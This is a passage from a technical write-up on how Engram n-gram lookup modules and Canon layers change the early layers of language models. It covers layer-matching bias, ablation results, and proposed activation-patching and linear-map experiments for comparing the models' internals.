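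The matching procedure may also exaggerate the shift in the lowest layers. It averages the positions of the five most similar baseline layers, so layer 1 would be matched to about layer 3 even if a model were compared with itself. This bias can't explain the result for layer 5, which has enough layers on either side to balance the average.

With Engram switched off, the trained model kept 29% of its performance on TriviaQA but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This shows that the model relies on Engram for facts, but it doesn't show where the baseline stores those facts or how it retrieves them.

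Larger models already use this design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters for runs of two to four tokens. That model omits the convolution because the gain didn't justify the added complexity, while a Qwen model described in *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) keeps it. In such models, researchers can read part of the local information directly from the table and only need to test what the gate depends on.

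### Comparing the two models' internals

A local module can improve a model for at least three reasons, each of which predicts something different about the early layers:

| Why the module helps | Early layers of the ordinary model | Early layers of the modified model |
|---|---|---|
| It takes over their work | Already build the same local information | Largely stop building it |
| It adds information they lacked | Build little or none of it | Change little |
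| It makes other computations easier to learn | May or may not build it | May change little, with larger differences elsewhere |

Benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases. Engram's gains could come from the first two together, since a table with billions of parameters may store many rare phrases that the baseline never learned. The first-block experiment with Canon layers suggests the third case, or that models need local information at every depth.

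To test whether Engram takes over work that the baseline's early layers do, researchers could start with names and words that the tokenizer always splits. Artificial splits such as "po|or" would work poorly because they would rarely have occurred when the n-gram tables were trained. In the baseline, researchers would replace the text before each name to check that the early layers' output depends mainly on the name. They would then patch attention outputs from one name to another to find the heads that combine a name's pieces.

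If the same patches have much less effect in the Engram model, but patching the retrieved vector has a large effect, the module is probably performing this function instead. If Canon layers also perform it, fewer heads should attend to the previous token on random text, or removing those heads should do less harm.

Even this wouldn't show that the module and the original layers compute the same function. To test that, researchers could fit a linear map from Engram's retrieved vectors to the baseline's early-layer outputs on some names, then use the map to replace those outputs on other names. If the baseline still recalls the right facts about the new names, the lookup provides the information its later layers need. As a control, researchers could fit a second map from the embeddings of the separate tokens, which would show how much of this success requires the n-gram table.

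Two independently trained models also differ for reasons unrelated to the module. The comparison therefore needs several training runs of each design, so that ordinary models can be compared with each other to measure how much their early layers vary by chance. It should also use checkpoints with equal loss, as Cheng and colleagues did for long texts. Otherwise, a model that learns faster may have different early layers only because it is further along in training.
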